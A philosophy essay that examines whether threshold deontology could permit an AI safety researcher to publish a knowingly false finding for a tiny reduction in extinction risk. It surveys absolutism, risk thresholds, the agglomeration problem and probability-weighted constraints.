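# Moral constraints under uncertainty: can a slim chance of averting AI catastrophe justify breaking one?

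## Constraints, thresholds and the case to be decided

Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even though they would leave the world better off. Threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, is a version on which people may break the rules against killing, lying and similar acts only when the harm at stake is large enough. Philosophers have developed this view mostly through imaginary cases in which everyone knows exactly what each choice will bring about. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar, himself a deontologist, admits that deontologists have been slow to deal with risk, although practically all real moral reasoning involves it.

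Suppose an AI safety researcher thinks there is a real chance that advanced AI systems will one day cause human extinction. She could publish a safety finding she knows is false. She believes this would make developers and governments slightly more careful and lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, compared with the best thing she could do without lying. We call this reduction the difference made, or Δp. As far as she can tell, nobody will die because she publishes. May she publish the finding?

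Her case falls between two easier ones. If a single lie were certain to prevent extinction, few people would want her to tell the truth. If a lie had one chance in a million of saving one stranger, hardly anyone would accept that as an excuse for faking research. Her case combines the stakes of the first with the odds of the second, and her effect on the outcome is so small that she could never find out whether she had any. Most people think this kind of lie is wrong, and most of them would not change their minds on learning that the liar had first calculated its expected value.

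### What a constraint is

The standard example is a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) calls this case Transplant. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, seem committed to saying the surgeon should kill the one, provided that nothing else of importance follows. Nearly everyone else rejects this. Yet most people think it permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five trapped workers and onto a track where it will kill one. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the objection to the surgeon must concern what he does to save the five.

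A constraint is a moral rule against a kind of act, such as killing or lying, that holds even when breaking it would do more good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a constraint gives each person a reason not to do the act herself, but no equally strong reason to stop other people from doing it. Even if the researcher's false report would prevent a dozen equally false reports from companies that want to look safe, a constraint against lying would still rule out publishing it.

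Critics find this paradoxical. If lies are bad, why would morality forbid one lie that prevents twelve? Many deontologists answer that each person must keep her own conduct in order. Critics reply that this sounds self-absorbed, because it puts her own moral record ahead of what happens to everyone else. That objection is stronger than usual when everyone's life might be at stake. But it is weaker against the researcher than it looks, because there is only a one-in-a-million chance that her obeying the constraint would change whether the world survives.

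Deontologists also disagree about where constraints come from, which matters a little for a lie. Agent-centred theories base constraints on the surgeon's own agency, on what he intends or does. That explanation applies directly to the researcher, who intends to deceive. Patient-centred theories base constraints on the victim, and an influential version gives everyone a right not to have their body, labour or talents used without their consent. The researcher does not use readers' bodies or talents by giving them a false paper. Perhaps he would be directing other people's labour without their consent, but that is a stretch, and a patient-centred theorist would do better to posit a separate right against deception.

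### Absolutists and threshold deontologists

Absolutism is the view that nobody may ever break certain constraints, whatever the consequences. Its most famous defender is Immanuel Kant. In his most famous example, from *On a Supposed Right to Lie* (1797), a murderer comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is inside. Kant holds that you must answer truthfully even then, and calls truthfulness a "sacred unconditional command of reason". Part of his argument rests on uncertainty. He argues that if you had told the truth, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house, so if your lie leads to the death, you are responsible for it even if you didn't foresee it.

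*Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) argues that Kant's famous essay is philosophy of law rather than ethics. On this reading, Kant was arguing that a right to lie would undermine contracts, an argument he borrowed from a 1750 pamphlet. The essay is therefore a weak basis for condemning the researcher. But Kant's absolutism does not rest on that essay alone. He also endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and in the researcher's case the world might literally perish.

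The other standard absolutist is Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1956 protested against Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. She argued that he had authorised mass murder by authorising the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, accepts a reading on which the same conviction drove her moral philosophy of those years. On this reading, she believed that murder is out of the question whatever the consequences, and that the Oxford philosophers of her day had lost the ability to say so. In her view a truly moral person would not even consider breaking such a rule to avert disaster, so someone who thought the same about lying would say that the researcher went wrong as soon as she began to estimate Δp. But a person can be an absolutist about murder and still think that some lies are fine, so absolutism stops the researcher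 only if it extends to lying, as Kant's did.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of good ends. In a footnote, Nozick raised the possibility that people may override these limits to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", but he left the question open.

Threshold deontologists accept the exception that Nozick left open. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares Transplant with a case in which nuclear devices are about to kill everyone between Washington and Boston, and the only way to disarm them is to kill an innocent bystander. An absolutist forbids both killings. A threshold deontologist forbids the surgeon from killing but permits killing the bystander, because saving millions of lives is enough to justify killing an innocent person and saving five is not. The legal philosopher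 Michael Moore called himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture. According to Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, Moore holds that one may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that one may, and perhaps must, when the number is large enough.

Moore's version of threshold deontology gives special weight to averting horrors, as opposed to improving the lives of people who are already comfortable. Extinction is plainly a horror for those who die in it. It is much less clear, on his view, whether the happy lives that extinction would prevent also count toward the threshold, so a careful threshold deontologist would start with the people now alive.

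On Johnson's account, the constraint still applies after the threshold is crossed. She borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between *infringing* a constraint, which is acting against it at all, and *violating* it, which is doing so impermissibly. Someone who kills the bystander to save millions infringes the constraint without violating it. He should still feel a kind of remorse, and he may owe reparations. By the same reasoning, a researcher who lied permissibly would still have wronged her readers to some degree, and being cheerful about it would count against her.

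The stringency ratio, k, is the number of lives an agent must save for each life she takes if the killing is to be justified. Thomas Nagel suggested fifty deaths as an example of an evil large enough to justify killing one innocent person, and Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, reads this as a ratio of 50 to 1. Moore sets the threshold for torture so high that almost no decision a real interrogator faces would meet it. The working figure here is k = 1,000, a round number of the sort philosophers use for illustration. Nobody has derived it, and a critic can always ask why the threshold is not 900 or 2,000.

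A lie takes no life, so k does not apply to it directly, and the researcher needs a separate harm threshold. Some versions of the theory set the same threshold for every constraint, so she would have to meet the same standard as a killer. More plausibly, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, and Cook thinks most threshold deontologists would follow common sense and set it much lower for lying than for murder. Lying to save a handful of people may well be all right. Faking a safety result is worse than lying to a murderer at the door, since it deceives a whole field about something the field exists to find out, but it is hard to believe that it is as bad as killing someone.

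This is a difficulty for Cook, who is answering Saul Smilansky's argument that a theory in which consequences sometimes override constraints is a mixture of two views and should not be called deontology. Cook replies that the thresholds are very high, and says a theory must have high thresholds to deserve the name. If a few lives are enough to justify a lie, then by Cook's own test the rule against lying is barely a constraint. A threshold deontologist cannot say that the researcher faces a serious moral barrier and also set that barrier trivially low. The sensible range for her threshold runs from somewhat more than a few lives to far fewer than a thousand.

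### Expected value, and a doctor with three drugs

Expected value is what you get by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. About eight billion people are alive. If extinction would kill them all, and the researcher's lie lowers its probability by one in a million, the expected number of lives saved is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

That is eight times the working threshold for a killing, and she only wants to lie. But this comparison may make her case look easier than it is, because 8,000 is an expected value and she would not save 8,000 people in any possible outcome. Her lie will either avert extinction and save everyone or, far more probably, save nobody. Threshold deontologists can disagree about whether a threshold should count expected lives, count the lives an act in fact saves, or require a decent probability of success.

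Deontologists need not reject expected-value calculations just because consequentialists use them. The numbers in such a calculation, which decision theorists call utilities, only have to measure how strongly reasons favour or oppose an outcome. As Lazar points out, a deontologist can give an outcome a bad score because someone did wrong in it. One could represent k = 1,000 by scoring a killing as a thousand times worse than a failure to save someone. Lazar does reject the most common argument for maximising expected value, which is that people who do so get more of what they want in the long run. Deontologists do not justify a wrong done now by good average results over many choices. The argument also suits extinction poorly, since extinction leaves no long run over which to average.

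The usual argument for taking probabilities into account is Frank Jackson's 1991 case. Jill is a doctor, and her patient John has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on uncertainty assigns +100 to a perfect cure, +90 to a partial one and −100 to John's death. If A's partial relief is treated as certain, A is worth 90, while B and C are each worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so Jill should prescribe A. With these figures, B would beat A only if its chance of being the poison were below 5%. If death were a hundred times worse, at −10,000, that chance would have to be below about one in a thousand.

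Philosophers use the case to separate three senses of "ought". In the fact-relative sense, Jill ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. In the evidence-relative sense, she ought to prescribe A. In the belief-relative sense, she ought to prescribe A if her beliefs match her evidence, but B if she has convinced herself without grounds that B is the cure. The example is so useful because Jill *knows* that A is the wrong choice in the fact-relative sense and ought to prescribe it anyway.

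The researcher's lie will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, so it is almost certain that, given the facts, she ought not to publish. That does not settle what she should do, just as Jill's complete certainty that A was not the best drug did not settle which drug to prescribe. The parallel is limited, because John both bears the risks of his treatment and stands to gain from it, and none of Jill's drugs requires her to wrong anybody. Jackson's case shows that probabilities matter to what one ought to do, but not that a good enough gamble can make lying permissible.

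Lazar stays neutral between the evidence-relative and belief-relative senses, but neutrality is harder to maintain in the researcher's case. If her beliefs alone set the standard, she could make it permissible to deceive people by becoming overconfident about her paper's influence. The probability that counts should be the one her evidence supports, so the one-in-a-million figure can help justify her deception only if it is that probability.

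### Two things to be unsure about

Jill is unsure only about what her drugs will do. Someone thinking of breaking a constraint can be unsure about two things, which are easy to confuse.

You may not know whether an act breaks a constraint. Sometimes the doubt is about consequences, as when an act might kill a bystander, but often it is about something else. You may half remember a promise and be unsure whether your plans would break it. You may have to defend yourself against someone without knowing whether he is attacking you or endangering you by accident, and on some views you may kill him only if he is attacking you. The researcher has hardly any doubt of this kind, because she knows that the finding is false and she wants people to believe it. If her data were instead ambiguous and she presented them as firmer than they were, she might not know whether she was lying.

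She may also not know whether the act will avert the catastrophe, and the researcher knows almost nothing about this. The usual examples exclude such uncertainty. Cook describes the disasters that pose a problem for absolutists as ones that a breach of a constraint could "only and certainly" prevent, and he quotes Nagel, who would override a prohibition only when the case for doing so is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". The researcher's reasons are weighty enough but clearly not certain.

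An act is easier to justify the less likely it is to break a constraint and the more likely it is to avert the disaster. A threshold deontologist has to consider both probabilities. An absolutist can ignore the chance of averting the disaster, since she thinks no catastrophe could justify breaking a constraint. But the chance of breaking one is a serious problem for her, because almost anything a person does carries some small risk of killing someone, and a rule against running any such risk would forbid nearly everything.

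## The risk paradox: acts that might break a constraint

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) asked what absolutists should do when they do not know whether an act would break a constraint. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting him. You believe that one may kill a culpable attacker to protect his victims, but never an innocent person, even one who is unwittingly about to cause a disaster. You cannot tell whether the skier wants the ten dead or has no idea they are there.

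You know that shooting will save the ten, but not whether the killing would be a wrong. The researcher's problem is the reverse. But philosophers have worked out the skier's problem in much more detail, and a threshold deontologist needs an answer to it before judging acts that are uncertain in both ways.

### Three rules for a doubtful shot

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, divides the absolutist's possible answers into three. The absolutist could refuse to shoot if there is any chance that the skier is innocent. She could treat the constraint as binding only when she is certain of his innocence, and otherwise decide by the consequences. Or she could adopt a risk threshold, so that a large enough benefit can justify the shot when the probability of breaking the constraint is below the threshold, but no benefit can when it is above. Huemer, too, means the probability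 that the agent's evidence supports.

Refusing to run any risk of breaking a constraint leads to the paralysis already mentioned. Suppose the duty to keep promises is absolute, as Huemer takes Kant to have thought. Anything a person does, even staying in bed, might break a promise she has forgotten, so if any risk is forbidden, all her options are wrong. Huemer gives another example in a later blog post, *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*. If a man knew that visiting his neighbour would infect and kill her, visiting her would be murder. If it were also absolutely wrong to take any chance of infecting and killing someone, nobody could ever go near anyone else.

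An absolutist might try to avoid the problem by limiting the constraint to intended harm. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm that one foresees as a side effect but not one that one intends. A pilot who attacks a military target cannot be sure that no civilians will die, but perhaps he can be sure that he is not trying to kill any. Huemer replies that people may have unconscious intentions, though the absolutist could count only conscious ones. His other reply is harder to answer. If you shoot the skier, you certainly intend to harm him, but you don't know whether he is innocent. You could say that you didn't intend to harm him *as an innocent person*. But a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender, the textbook example of someone the doctrine is supposed to condemn, could offer the same defence, because his plan would have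 worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier.

Conversely, if the constraint applies only when an act is certain to break it, it will almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. It would be permissible to shoot a skier who was 99.9% likely to be innocent if enough good would come of it. An absolutist who holds this view could still require the good to far outweigh the harm, but her position would then be hard to distinguish from threshold deontology.

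The remaining option is a risk threshold, which most people would have suggested first. Huemer tests it on criminal trials, partly because many absolutists, including Anscombe, do not accept that it would be wrong to kill an innocent skier who threatens other people's lives. Anscombe did hold that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Under a 5% threshold, a court may punish a defendant only if the chance that he is innocent is no more than 5%. If two defendants each have a 4% chance of being innocent, the court may punish both, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which exceeds the threshold. With any standard of proof short of certainty, a country that holds enough trials is practically certain to punish some innocent people. If it is wrong to set up a system knowing that it will do this, then criminal justice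 is wrong altogether.

A commenter on Huemer's post objected that this is unfair to Anscombe. Any sensible person knows that some of her beliefs are false, yet she does not knowingly believe anything false. In the same way, a judge who knows that some of his convictions must have been mistaken has not knowingly punished an innocent man. The objection seems right about the word "knowingly" and may well rescue what Anscombe wrote. But the judge still has to decide how sure he must be before he passes sentence, and any level short of certainty is a risk threshold.

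### The second skier

Jackson and Smith's objection to risk thresholds needs another skier. He is on a different slope and is about to kill a different ten people. Let each skier have a 6% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and suppose that you accept a risk threshold of 10%. You may shoot the first skier, because 6% is below 10%, and you may shoot the second for the same reason. The chance that both are guilty is 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836. If you shoot both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is therefore

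1 − 0.8836 = 0.1164,

or about 11.6%. You may take either shot, but you may not take both.

Changing the threshold t does not solve the problem. If two independent acts each carry a risk of almost t, together they carry a risk of almost 2t − t², which is greater than t for every t strictly between 0 and 1. The combined risk rises with the number of skiers. If you killed twelve, each still 94% likely to be a murderer, you would be more likely than not to kill someone innocent.

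This is the agglomeration problem, in which acts that are permissible one by one can be forbidden together, or the reverse. The risk threshold violates a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. Huemer includes "whether or not" because some acts interfere with each other. A bomb disposal officer might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but blow herself up by cutting both. Shooting the two skiers involves no such interference, because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is innocent or on what happens to the people below him.

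The reverse can happen when a theory gives absolute priority to doing something, so that two acts that are each wrong are right together. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 who thinks that one artistic masterpiece outweighs any amount of modest help to the poor. Two struggling artists need $10,000 each, and each has slightly too small a chance of producing a masterpiece to reach the donor's threshold. Either gift on its own would be a mistake, because the money would do more good among the poor, but the donor ought to make both because the two artists together have a good enough chance of producing a masterpiece.

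You could accept these results, but then what you may do depends on how you count your actions. Shooting two skiers is forbidden if it counts as one action, but each shot is permitted if they count as two. It is hard to believe that somebody's life could depend on how we count.

### Counting the risk to each victim

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 on behalf of deontologists who base constraints on the rights of individual victims. On their view, the risk that matters is the risk to each person. Each skier has a 6% chance of being killed unjustly. The chance that at least one of them is killed unjustly is 11.6%, but no single person faces that risk or could complain about it, so you may shoot both. The same reasoning permits a criminal justice system that is certain to punish some innocent people, since it may still expose each of them to only a small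 risk.

This reply is attractive because it explains why the risks should not be added up, but it does not cover every case. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018), a thesis that defends absolutism against this line of attack, describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions. Each needs its own drug, and each drug might harm her. If each drug has a 6% chance of doing so, each falls below a 10% threshold, but together they give her about a 17% chance of harm. All the risk falls on one person with one set of rights, so the agglomeration problem returns. Huemer also notices this kind of case, and allows that it may be less troubling because it is rarer.

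His main answer is a case he calls War Options. Joe is a soldier in a just war who can end it in three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, who have a 10% chance of all being innocent and a 90% chance of all being combatants. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a threshold of 10% per victim, Joe may not shoot the brother, because 10.1% is too high. He may bomb the building, and he may destroy the city, because beforehand each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being in the one the computer picks. If he had to choose between shooting the brother and destroying the city, he would have to destroy the city.

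The expected number of innocent deaths is about 0.1 for the brother, 50 for the building and 1,000,000 for the city. A theory on which Joe should choose the city is unacceptable. Defenders of the reply could adjust the threshold, but Huemer can adjust the case to match. The case refutes the combination of two ideas: that risks to different people count separately, and that there is an absolute threshold, so that a risk just above it outranks any number of risks at or below it. It does not refute the first idea alone, so a deontologist who gave up the threshold could still care about how risk is spread between people.

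### A ban on risky combinations

Patrick Hawley, in a reply also published in 2008, defends absolutism by applying the risk threshold to combinations of acts as well as single acts. As Lee-Stronach reports it, Hawley's rule first eliminates every option whose chance of breaking the constraint is above the threshold, and then you choose among the rest, perhaps by maximising expected utility. In the case of the two skiers, you may shoot one but not both, so ten people will die on the other slope. Those ten might reasonably object that the skier above them was no more likely to be innocent than the one you shot.

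Someone might accept that for two skiers, but Huemer thinks the approach loses all its appeal when applied to a policy. A legal system could punish a defendant only when the chance that he is innocent is below one thousandth of the risk threshold. With a threshold of 10%, that means less than one chance in 10,000. A million convictions at that level of risk would still include about a hundred innocent people. The chance of punishing at least one innocent person would be almost 100%, so the approach forbids this legal system, even though it is far more cautious than any real one.

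It is also unclear whose acts belong in the combination. If everyone's do, each conviction anywhere in the country raises the standard of proof for the next one, until no evidence is good enough. If only the agent's own acts count, each person may take only a limited total moral risk over a lifetime, so the standard depends on who is on the jury. In Huemer's example, one jury may convict on a 95% probability of guilt, while another needs 99% because it has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent.

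Lee-Stronach adds a case in which Hawley's rule eliminates every option. A doctor has thirty patients. For each, there is a 90% chance that drug A will cure her and drug B will harm her, and a 10% chance of the reverse. The doctor has absolute rules against harming patients and against giving a drug that is more likely than another to harm them, with an extremely lax risk threshold of 95%. The chance that drug A suits all thirty is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so giving it to everyone has about a 96% chance of harming somebody, and she must rule it out. Giving everyone drug B is much worse. Mixing the drugs breaks the second rule, because she would knowingly give some patients the drug more likely to harm them. No option is left, although she should obviously give everyone drug A.

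### Tarsney's threshold of one half

The thresholds so far have been arbitrary. There is no clear reason why an act with a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be permitted and one with a 28% chance absolutely forbidden. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from stochastic dominance, a principle of rational choice that is very hard to reject.

Tarsney explains the principle with a coin toss. One ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, another pays $2 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. The tails ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, but you should obviously take it, because it gives you the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning at least $2. One option stochastically dominates another when, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to give you that much or more, and for some level it is more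 likely to. The principle is that you should never choose a dominated option. To apply it, you only need to rank the outcomes from worst to best, without saying how much better one is than another. This suits absolutists, who don't like putting numbers on wrongs.

Now suppose you have a ticket to a big game this afternoon, and you dimly remember promising your friend Petunia that you would help paint her house. You think promises are absolute. The worst outcome is that you promised and go to the game. Next comes painting when you never promised, which Tarsney scores at +5, and then going to the game when you never promised, at +20. The best is that you promised and you paint, because keeping an absolute duty outranks any amount of fun. This is how likely each choice is to do at least as well as each level:

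| Choice | Chance you promised | At least +5 | At least +20 | Keeps a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Game | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Paint | 49% | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| Game | 49% | 51% | 51% | 0% |

When the chance that you promised is 50%, painting is at least as good in every column and better in two, so it dominates and you ought to paint. At 49%, the game is slightly more likely than painting to get you +20 or better, so painting no longer dominates and the principle allows you to go to the game. Nobody has to choose this threshold, because it follows from the ranking. If there is a one-in-three chance that your team loses and you have a miserable afternoon, the threshold falls from one half to 40%. The argument does not depend on absolutism, since it also works if keeping or breaking a promise has a very large finite value.

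The problem is that the threshold is the same for every constraint. Tarsney admits that nobody thinks a judge may disregard the rule against punishing the innocent because the defendant is only 49% likely to be innocent. He replies that avoiding dominated options is only a minimum requirement, and that deontologists can add stricter rules on other grounds. He also reports in a footnote that the threshold can fall close to zero when an agent is very uncertain about everything else that bears on her choice, and that it falls further for more serious wrongs. Both points are fair, but a minimum of 50% gives almost no guidance about a skier with a 6% chance of being innocent, and the stricter rules would need their own justification.

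To deal with the agglomeration problem, Tarsney proposes that deontologists should judge each choice by itself. Deontologists already hold that you may not tell a lie now to stop yourself from telling five later, which suggests that they do not add up a person's wrongs across different occasions. On this view, shooting the first skier and shooting the second are separate choices. If each shot is permissible, so is the pair, and the 11.6% figure is irrelevant.

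Jackson and Smith also consider a case in which you can kill both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney answers that you would still be making two choices and carrying them out with one movement. He compares this to pressing a button that both tells a friend a white lie and steals from a company, when other buttons would have done only one or the other. But if you *cannot* shoot the skiers separately, and must kill both with one bullet or neither, you have only one choice, with an 11.6% risk, and a 10% threshold forbids it. So you may kill both with one bullet only if you could also have used two. Tarsney calls this result extremely counterintuitive, but accepts it because he thinks every other way for an absolutist to handle risk has drawbacks at least as serious.

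### Ranking wrongs above other harms

Lee-Stronach thinks much of this debate has had the wrong target. Some absolutist theories forbid an act because of its own features, whatever the alternatives. He proves that no such theory can handle risk if it also meets three modest conditions: it always gives a verdict, it sometimes forbids acts that are not certain to be wrong, and it never requires an option that is worse than another in some possible situations and better in none. Suppose the theory forbids giving a patient a drug because the drug is too risky. Now suppose the only alternative is a drug that is certain to kill her. The first drug at least gives her a chance, but the theory must still forbid it, because its verdict doesn't depend on the alternatives.

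Other absolutists compare the options before they forbid anything. Lee-Stronach imagines someone who has to play Russian roulette on a stranger with either five bullets or six. Both acts are wrong, and he should be ashamed of either, but he ought to use five. Lee-Stronach argues that the famous absolutists can be read this way. Anscombe, for example, wrote that a commander who attacks military targets as carefully as he can is not a murderer, even if he is statistically certain to kill some innocent people. But she thought "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities" makes the killing murder, so the commander has to consider what else he could do.

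An absolutist who compares options still has to say how a chance of wrongdoing compares with everything else. Giving a violation infinite disvalue, the obvious way to represent an absolute constraint, does not work. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (not Jackson's co-author) describes a doctor choosing between three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million chance of causing a fatal reaction. Any positive probability of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so the three medicines come out equally bad and the doctor has no reason to choose the safest.

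Lee-Stronach instead ranks one consideration above the other. His theory gives each outcome a finite score for each consideration, and you choose the option with the best expected score on the higher one, using the lesser score only to break ties. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering, because a dictionary sorts words by their second letters only when their first letters are the same. Doctors who rank their patients' lives first will now give the safest medicine. The new problem is that exact ties are rare, and the tiniest difference in the risk to the higher consideration overrides everything below it. In Lee-Stronach's main example, an official who puts pedestrians' lives above passengers' satisfaction has to decide whether to raise a speed limit. She would have to refuse any improvement for passengers, however large, if it increased the risk to pedestrians by an arbitrarily small amount.

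His solution is to neglect small probabilities. The official ignores any possibility that is too unlikely compared with the likeliest one, for instance when the odds are longer than 1 to 99, and ranks her options on what remains. Lee-Stronach does not want one cut-off for all occasions. She should use whichever cut-off would have the best expected results if she followed it as a rule, given the stakes, the quality of her information and how much time she has. (Smith mentions a quite different approach, which caps the total harm that any number of lesser evils can add up to.)

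Any cut-off brings back the agglomeration problem. Lee-Stronach replies that the problem depends on describing the possibilities vaguely, but a more precise description doesn't always help. Suppose each of a hundred skiers has a 0.5% chance of being innocent. The odds that any one of them is innocent are 1 to 199, so you ignore that possibility. The more precise possibility "only the seventeenth skier is innocent" is also 199 times less likely than "all of them are guilty", so you ignore it and every other possibility like it. You therefore shoot all hundred, although the chance that at least one is innocent is about 39%. If you had listed only "all guilty" and "at least one innocent", you could not have ignored either.

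Lee-Stronach says that which list to use depends on the background moral theory. If that theory is concerned with the risk to particular people, you should list them separately, but if it is concerned with whether anybody at all is wronged, you should not. This may be correct, but it returns the problem to the theory that needed a solution. It also brings back the idea of counting risk per victim, along with its difficulties. Smith follows Lee-Stronach in using more than one score and in ignoring negligible risks, but warns that negligible risks could at worst make the whole framework fail. He would define them by how abnormal an outcome would be, rather than by how improbable it is.

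### A finite weight

Huemer's own solution is to drop the assumption that caused the problem. Suppose that the reason against breaking a constraint has a large but finite weight, W, measured by the amount of good needed to outweigh it. Then a probability p of breaking the constraint gives you a reason of weight p × W against the act. This reason gets stronger gradually as the risk rises, so there is no risk threshold. Absolutists cannot accept this solution because they deny that W is finite, but threshold deontologists already believe that it is, since W is their harm threshold.

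If we take k = 1,000, killing an innocent person counts as much as losing 1,000 lives, so a 6% chance of doing so counts as much as losing 0.06 × 1,000 = 60. Shooting the first skier would save only ten, so you may not shoot him. You could shoot only if his chance of being innocent were at most 1%. This limit is stricter than the absolutist's 10% threshold, which allowed the shot. Absolutists who adopt a risk threshold can be surprisingly permissive about risks below it.

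Suppose each avalanche threatens a hundred people instead of ten. Each shot now has a weight of 60 against it and saves 100 people, so you may take it. Together, the two shots have a weight of 120 against them and save 200, so you may take both. The agglomeration problem disappears because each additional skier adds both to the weight against shooting and to the number of people saved. This result depends on counting the expected number of violations, which is 0.12, rather than the 11.64% chance of at least one, which would make the weight against both shots only 116.4. With that lower weight, if each shot saved 59 people, you could take neither shot separately, since 59 is less than 60, but you could take both together, since 118 is more than 116.4. To avoid this inconsistency, killing two innocent people has to count as twice as bad as killing one.

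The rule also handles an argument that Tarsney uses to challenge absolutists. Suppose someone runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten people for certain, which seems permissible. If so, a thousand people may each do the same for different groups of ten. If they may, then one person may do it a thousand times over her life, or all at once, or by pressing a single button. She is then about 99.996% likely to kill at least one innocent person. Next, suppose the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people are sure to die, and finally that she knows their names. She is now killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which no absolutist can allow. Tarsney thinks the absolutist's least bad option is to reject the step from making a thousand choices to making one, which relies on the same strange distinction as the bullets case.

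A threshold deontologist need not draw a line anywhere between the first act and the last. The first saves ten people and causes 0.01 expected innocent deaths, and the last saves 10,000 and causes ten deaths, so both have a ratio of 1,000 to 1, which is exactly k. If she accepts that ratio, she is already committed to accepting the last act. If she thinks it is too low, she should reject the first act too, which is not absurd, because a 1% chance of killing an innocent person is high.

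Some deontologists will not want this solution. Tarsney thinks that treating wrongs as quantities to multiply and add gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. Sergio Tenenbaum, whose doubts the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions, rejects multiplying by probability at all. According to Lee-Stronach, Jackson and Smith argued in 2016 that threshold deontologists face the risk paradox too. Some do. A threshold deontologist who added a flat ban on shooting anyone more than 10% likely to be innocent would face the same paradox as the absolutist. But her theory doesn't require this ban, and the p × W rule gives her a reason not to add it.

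So threshold deontologists have a workable way to treat doubt about whether an act breaks a constraint, which is to multiply the constraint's weight by the probability that the act breaks it. Suppose that it would take saving a hundred lives to justify publishing a finding the researcher knew to be false. If her data are ambiguous, and there is a 30% chance that her confident summary of them is a lie, the reason against publishing has a weight of thirty lives rather than a hundred.

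The p × W rule tells a threshold deontologist how to weigh a doubtful wrong, but not how to weigh a doubtful benefit. In setting up the problem, Huemer assumed that the agent *knows* her act would produce the good, as you know that stopping a skier would save the people below him. His blog post goes further, saying that people who think large enough benefits can justify violating rights should also accept that large enough *expected* benefits can justify risking a violation. The p × W rule does not establish this, because a threshold deontologist could discount a doubtful wrong by its probability and still insist, with Nagel, that the good which excuses it must be extremely certain. Threshold deontologists might also disagree about whether small chances of averting a harm add up over many acts, as small chances of doing wrong evidently do. The discount does not help the researcher, whose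 doubts are all about the benefit.

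## What the threshold measures: actual harm, expected harm or probability

Threshold deontologists say that a constraint gives way when enough harm is at stake, but they rarely explain what this means when nobody knows what an act will achieve. Alexander, summarising Moore's view, puts the threshold at a certain number of "lives at risk", just after describing it as the number of innocent people one can save. These numbers are the same when an act is certain to save everyone in danger. In the researcher's case, eight billion lives are at risk if AI might cause extinction, but her lie would save an expected 8,000 and will almost certainly save none. Whether she has reached the threshold depends on which of these numbers she should compare with it.

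The differences are easier to see in a case with a definite victim. Suppose a device will destroy a city of a million people, and the only thing that might stop it is killing an innocent bystander who is far enough away to survive the explosion. This case, which we can call Device, is Johnson's case of the nuclear devices without the certainty that the killing would work. Here Δp is the chance that killing the bystander would save the city, and k is still 1,000.

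### Four readings of the threshold

On the actual-harm reading, you may break a constraint only if doing so would in fact avert enough harm. You may kill the bystander if his death would stop the device and so save a million people, but not otherwise. Perhaps this is the right account of what you ought to do in the fact-relative sense. But you don't know whether killing him would stop the device, so you cannot use the rule to decide, just as Jill could not use the rule "prescribe the cure".

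On the actual-harm reading, whether someone acts rightly also depends on luck. Suppose Ann faces Device and kills the bystander for a one in 10,000 chance of success, and it works. Ben faces it on another occasion and kills the bystander for a 99% chance of success, and it fails. On this reading, Ann did what she ought to have done and Ben did something terrible. Those verdicts are the wrong way round if we want to know whom to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we would blame Jill for prescribing one of the two risky drugs even if she happened to pick the cure.

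Jill's safe drug is a counterexample to the proposal that we make the actual-harm reading usable by doing whatever is most likely to be right given the facts. The proposal also does badly in Device, where you could kill the bystander if the chance of success were 51% but not if it were 49%, whether the device threatened a city or the whole human race. Permission to kill would depend on whether success was more likely than not, although the theory was supposed to be about how much harm is at stake.

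In Device, everyone will at least know by the next morning whether the city survived. But the researcher's effect is undetectable, so nobody could use the actual-harm reading to judge her, even in hindsight.

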